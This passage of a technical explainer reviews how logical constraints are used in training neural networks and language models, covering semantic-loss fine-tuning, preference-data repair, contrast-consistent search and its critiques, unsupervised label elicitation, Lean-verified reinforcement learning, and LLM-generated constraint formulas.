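DeepProbLog and the plain network did about equally well when the formula had very few or very many clauses. In between, where the task was hardest for the plain network, DeepProbLog was more accurate. A more complicated hidden relationship between inputs and concepts hurt the plain network's performance but hardly affected DeepProbLog's.

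The advantage was largest with small networks. The plain network caught up as the researchers added layers, much as the sequential model had learned the rules without being given them. But the plain network predicts only the final label, not the concepts. Someone who needs the concepts has to apply the rule during training, because without it the training data contain no information about what the concepts are.

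## What role do logical constraints play in training language models?

A rule about driving labels refers to outputs that the network produces for every object. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no fixed output for a statement such as "a magpie is a bird". Its contradictions appear only when someone compares separate answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

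Researchers have tried to remove such contradictions with a constraint loss. They have also used logic to clean up or replace labels and to judge finished answers.

### Fine-tuning on facts and rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, estimate the probability that a statement is true by asking a language model. If the model answers "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" with probability 0.9, they take 0.9 as the probability that an albatross is a bird. They use these probabilities to compute the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a small dataset to reduce this loss, and call the resulting models LoCo-LMs.

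Suppose the model gives "an albatross is a bird" 0.9 and "an albatross can fly" 0.3. The rule "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" then holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and training can raise this by making the model doubt that an albatross is a bird. An earlier paper on the method, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), warns that semantic loss alone can make a model less factual for this reason. The remedy is to join known facts to the rule. "An albatross is a bird, and if it is a bird, it can fly" is true in only one world, where both statements are true, and the loss becomes

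−log 0.9 − log 0.3

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the label "yes" for both questions. When the antecedent is known to be true, the loss therefore has the same effect as using a program to derive "an albatross can fly" beforehand and adding it to the training data. When the antecedent is known to be false, the rule does not constrain the consequent, so the loss trains only the antecedent.

In their first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Macaw with 770 million parameters. The training data had 1,072 facts about 7 kinds of animal, plant or object, and the test data had 12,636 facts about 85 others. They held back the facts that appear only as consequents of rules, then in further runs supplied a random share of all the facts:

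| Training | Facts, F1 | Implications satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 83% |
| None, with a solver repairing the answers | 0.91 | 91% |
| Ordinary, consequents held back | 0.03 | 72% |
| With rules, consequents held back | 0.96 | 99% |
| Ordinary, 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 82% |
| With rules, 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 92% |
| Ordinary, 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 90% |
| With rules, 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 93% |
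| Ordinary, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 98% |
| With rules, 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 98% |

The large gap in the third and fourth rows is partly due to a weak baseline. About 90% of the facts are false, such as "a computer is a bird", and ordinary training taught the model to call nearly everything false. With 10% of the facts, roughly a hundred, ordinary training was as accurate as training with the rules and only slightly less consistent. A fairer test would use the rules to derive new facts, then train on them in the ordinary way. Calanzone and colleagues don't report such a test, but their results with 75% of the facts suggest that ordinary training does very well once it has the labels.

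The second experiment used Llama 2, a family of general language models from 2023, and added rules about negation. A model should give opposite answers to "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism", but the version with 70 billion parameters answered "true" to both.

| | Facts, F1 | Implications satisfied | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
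| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.27 | 45% | 34% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 69% | 13% |
| 7 billion, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 42% | 10% |
| 7 billion, implication rules | 0.98 | 98% | 1% |
| 7 billion, implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 79% | 82% |

Training on implications alone gave almost perfect scores for implications and facts, but the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Adding the negation rules fixed most of this but lowered the other two scores. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm fluency. However, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 62 with the combined rules and to 117 with ordinary fine-tuning.

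### Does the consistency transfer?

The combined rules did help on unfamiliar facts. In another test, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked about 432 narrower ones that inherit those properties. The F1 score for facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72. But the model's score for reasoning backwards, from "it is not an animal" to "it is not a bird", fell from 84% to 59%.

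The evidence for transfer to longer chains of reasoning is much weaker. Calanzone and colleagues tested the models trained on animal facts on 302 trees of scientific statements, without further training. In one tree, "the ice melts" and "melting is a kind of phase change" lead eventually to "the mass of the ice will not change". The model trained on implications satisfied 98% of the steps at every depth, while the original model satisfied 87% in the shallowest trees and about 60% in deeper ones.

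Every statement in these trees is true, so a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. When prompted to answer "yes" or "no", the model trained on implications answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and gave invalid answers to the other 78. The model trained only on negation also answered "yes" almost every time and satisfied 99% of the steps, despite having no training on implications. The model trained on both kinds of rule sometimes answered "no" and satisfied 68% to 69% of the steps, which is below the original model's score for shallow trees and slightly above it for deep ones. A useful test of transfer would need false statements too.

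### Cleaning up contradictory preferences

Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which a person says which of two answers is better. These judgments should be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, use this rule to correct the data before training instead of adding it to the loss. Their method, REPAIR, gives each answer a score:

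score = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / comparisons entered

It then ranks the answers by score and writes a new set of comparisons that agree with the ranking.

Suppose annotators preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. The first three judgments form a cycle, so at least one must be removed or reversed. A has two wins and one loss, for a score of 0.33. B and C each have one win and one loss, for a score of 0, and D scores −1. REPAIR therefore reverses "C beats A", drops the comparison between B and C because they tie, and adds that B and C both beat D. The new comparisons are consistent, but A ranks first only because someone happened to compare it with D. If C really was better than A, REPAIR has replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

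To test the method, Liu and colleagues took comparisons between summaries of the same text, randomly reversed 10% of them, and fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same answer when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| With 10% of labels reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| After REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

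The cleaned data made the model more consistent but no better at predicting which summary people prefer. The cleaned data also contained twice as many comparisons, which may account for some of the gain in consistency. Consistency can still be useful by itself when a program uses the model's comparisons to sort items, since sorting assumes there are no cycles.

Transitivity may also be the wrong rule for some data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied the choices of seven language models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often explained cycles in those choices better than one ranking with random errors. An old voting puzzle shows how consistent rankings can combine into a cycle. Suppose three equally important standards rank the options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two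 of the three standards put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the overall preferences form a cycle even though each standard is transitive. If people's judgments also mix standards, forcing them into one ranking removes real information along with the errors.

### Searching for truth inside a model

The methods above need facts or human judgments to start from. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use a logical rule without labels. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) contain better information.

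Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word is harder to detect.
4. Train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn the activations into a probability that each text is true.

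Only the probe learns, and the language model stays the same. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the smaller probability unless it is near zero. The second term alone would allow 0 for both. With p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, while two answers of 0.5 give 0 and 0.25. The loss is zero only when one text gets 1 and the other gets 0.

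This is the "exactly one class" rule again, with two classes and no labelled examples to show which is which. A probe that gets every answer backwards can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the probe's answers or of their reverse, whichever was higher.

On ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced the two answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also misled one model, UnifiedQA, by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the method could recover what a model had learned even when its answers were wrong.

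### Almost anything can satisfy the rule

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, the probe can answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

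The proof shows only that such probes can exist, and training could still tend to produce probes that track the truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them instead identified the added word every time.

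A more realistic version added the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In either case, the probes were not detecting whether the answer was true.

The logical rule also seems to have contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, has no rule about negation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it gave similar answers to contrast-consistent search, and they cite an earlier analysis by Scott Emmons that put it at 97% to 98% as effective. Pairing each question with both answers probably accounts for most of the method's success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing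 of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the final word, and that the method then relies on the uncertain assumption that the next most prominent difference is truth.

Adding more rules might not help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model has to predict text by many kinds of people, so it probably represents what various groups and characters believe. Those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, so they can satisfy the rules with the wrong meaning, as reasoning shortcuts do.

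### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely much less on logic. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that a pretrained language model finds easy to predict from each other, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of logical conflicts)

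where α is a weight. To get each log-probability, the researchers show the model all the other labelled examples and ask for the missing label. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42, and if it gives each 0.6, the sum is −2.04. A high score means that the labels seem to follow one idea that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. When a new label conflicts with an old one, the program tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keeps the best. It accepts any change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers the score, which helps the search escape poor early choices. It accepts these lower-scoring changes less often as the search continues.

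The logical rules are simple. Two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A. Wen and colleagues included them because giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. The rule about different answers prevents labelling every answer "true", but labelling every answer "false" still satisfies it, just as a network that never reports a raven satisfies "all ravens are black". The mixed starting labels and the model's existing concept of a correct answer most likely prevent that outcome.

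Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake because the results were so good, but one of them confirmed them independently, using different code and another model. Llama 3 models trained on their own labels matched models trained on correct labels at judging solutions to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. Models trained this way did better than models trained on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, though each human label came from one person and the test used the majority vote of four. Models trained on either their own labels or correct ones reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators.

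They then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled. Overall, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, but higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and coding. The judge was another model that Anthropic uses in production, so these scores don't directly measure what people would prefer.

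The method fails when the model wouldn't associate the desired concept with the task. Wen and colleagues paired poems, counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, and asked the model to judge which was better without telling it this rule. Its labels didn't contradict one another, but they were no more accurate than random labels.

This fits the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which treats the method as a preference for sets of labels to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. The theory predicts success when the model's prior is close to the process that generated the real data. It describes the whole procedure as semi-supervised because pretraining supplies information that the labels don't. By this account, most of the information comes from pretraining, and the logical rule removes a few bad solutions.

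### A proof checker as the judge

Feedback can be much stricter in mathematics, because a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean. In reinforcement learning, a model makes complete attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 when Lean accepts a proof and 0 otherwise, nobody has to supply a correct proof.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, was trained this way. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the formal statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, giving them a combined score at the silver-medal level. People had translated the contest problems into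 Lean by hand, and some of the solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, is a simpler example. Suppose it writes 32 proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts four of them, for an average reward of 0.125. Training then changes the model according to

(reward − average reward) × slope of log P(proof)

where P(proof) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text of a proof. The accepted proofs have a factor of 0.875, so they become more likely, while the rejected ones have −0.125 and become less likely. (In practice, the training also rescales these factors.) The largest version of the model proved 88.9% of the theorems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, when it could make up to 8,192 attempts at each.

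Lean's verdict isn't differentiable, but this kind of training doesn't need it to be. The gradient comes from the model's own probability for the text it wrote, so the checker can be an ordinary program that returns yes or no. This avoids having to replace "and" and "if-then" with smooth functions, which have odd side effects, but it also means that a half-satisfied rule gets no reward.

However, the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn. If Lean rejects all 32 proofs, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Both systems therefore create easier problems. AlphaProof practised on variations of a hard contest problem, and DeepSeek used a language model to split theorems into smaller steps that a prover could manage. Semantic loss, by contrast, also counts worlds that the network would almost never choose, so it can guide the network towards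 a solution that no sample has reached.

These systems fit Sutton's preference for search and computation because people supply the rules of valid proof and the model has to discover which steps are useful.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so the claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is false for them, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A translation can also make a problem too easy. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to no actual case. This is close to vacuous satisfaction, but the error is in the statement rather than in what the model learned.

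A mistranslated problem may do little harm in training, because proving or disproving it is still practice in valid reasoning, but the mistranslation matters when someone relies on the result. The same method is also hard to apply to tasks without an exact formal statement, such as describing a street scene.

### Letting a model write the rules

Language models can also help write constraints for other networks. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tested this on 18 tasks, including digit addition, Sudoku and the driving rules from ROAD-R. Each language model received a plain-English description of the task and a list of the statements it could use, with their meanings. It then had to write a propositional formula, either directly or as a short Python program.

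The researchers compared the worlds this formula allows with those an expert's formula allows. Precision is the share of the generated formula's worlds that are correct, recall is the share of the correct worlds that it includes, and F1 combines the two. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had the best average F1 across several prompts and output formats, at 0.79. The other models ranged from 0.71 down to 0.04. A detailed description raised the average over all models from 0.33 to 0.46. Letting the model write Python with a constraint library also helped.

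A high F1 can hide a serious error. One of the paper's examples is the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Its three statements can each be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds, and the rule forbids one. Suppose a model leaves out the condition about the road and writes "if the light is green, the car moves forward". This formula allows six of the seven correct worlds and no wrong ones, so precision is 100%, recall is 86% and F1 is 0.92. The missing world is the one in which the car stops at a green light because something is in the way. A network with this formula built into its output layer can never predict that the car should stop there.

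The researchers next built the generated formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, which give forbidden outputs a probability of zero, and compared them with layers that used the expert's formulas. They used the best prompt and format for this test. gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas allowed exactly the right worlds. One smaller model failed to produce a usable formula for six tasks, and another failed for seven.

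On average, using the generated formulas instead of the expert's lowered the networks' F1 by less than 0.03. Individual results are hard to interpret because some networks did noticeably worse even when the generated formula was equivalent to the expert's, as on CIFAR-100, where F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.27. On the driving rules, gpt-oss-120b got the formula slightly wrong and F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.22, but the error may not be the cause.

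Formulas that allowed too many worlds did little damage. On the Warcraft maps, the generated formula allowed 1.75 times as many worlds as it should have, and F1 fell by only 0.03, presumably because the network learned from labelled examples to avoid the extra ones. But training cannot restore a world that the formula excludes. For one task, a smaller model, qwen3-8b, wrote a formula that kept only 2% of the correct worlds, and F1 dropped by 0.11.

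The largest model tested had 117 billion parameters, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. Several of the tasks are standard, so their rules may have appeared in a language model's training data, and a company's own rules could be harder. On a separate set of 85 combinatorial problems, gpt-oss-120b's F1 was only 0.32.

People also had to choose the statements for the experiment and explain what each one meant. This includes stating facts so obvious that a description may omit them. Cheng and colleagues give the example "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry read *Walden*." A literal translation into logic doesn't imply that Harry gained knowledge, because nothing in it says that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book.

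A language model can therefore save much of the time it takes to translate English rules into formulas, which people can then read and correct. People still need to know which rules are true of their data, because a rule with exceptions penalises some correct predictions even if the translation is perfect.
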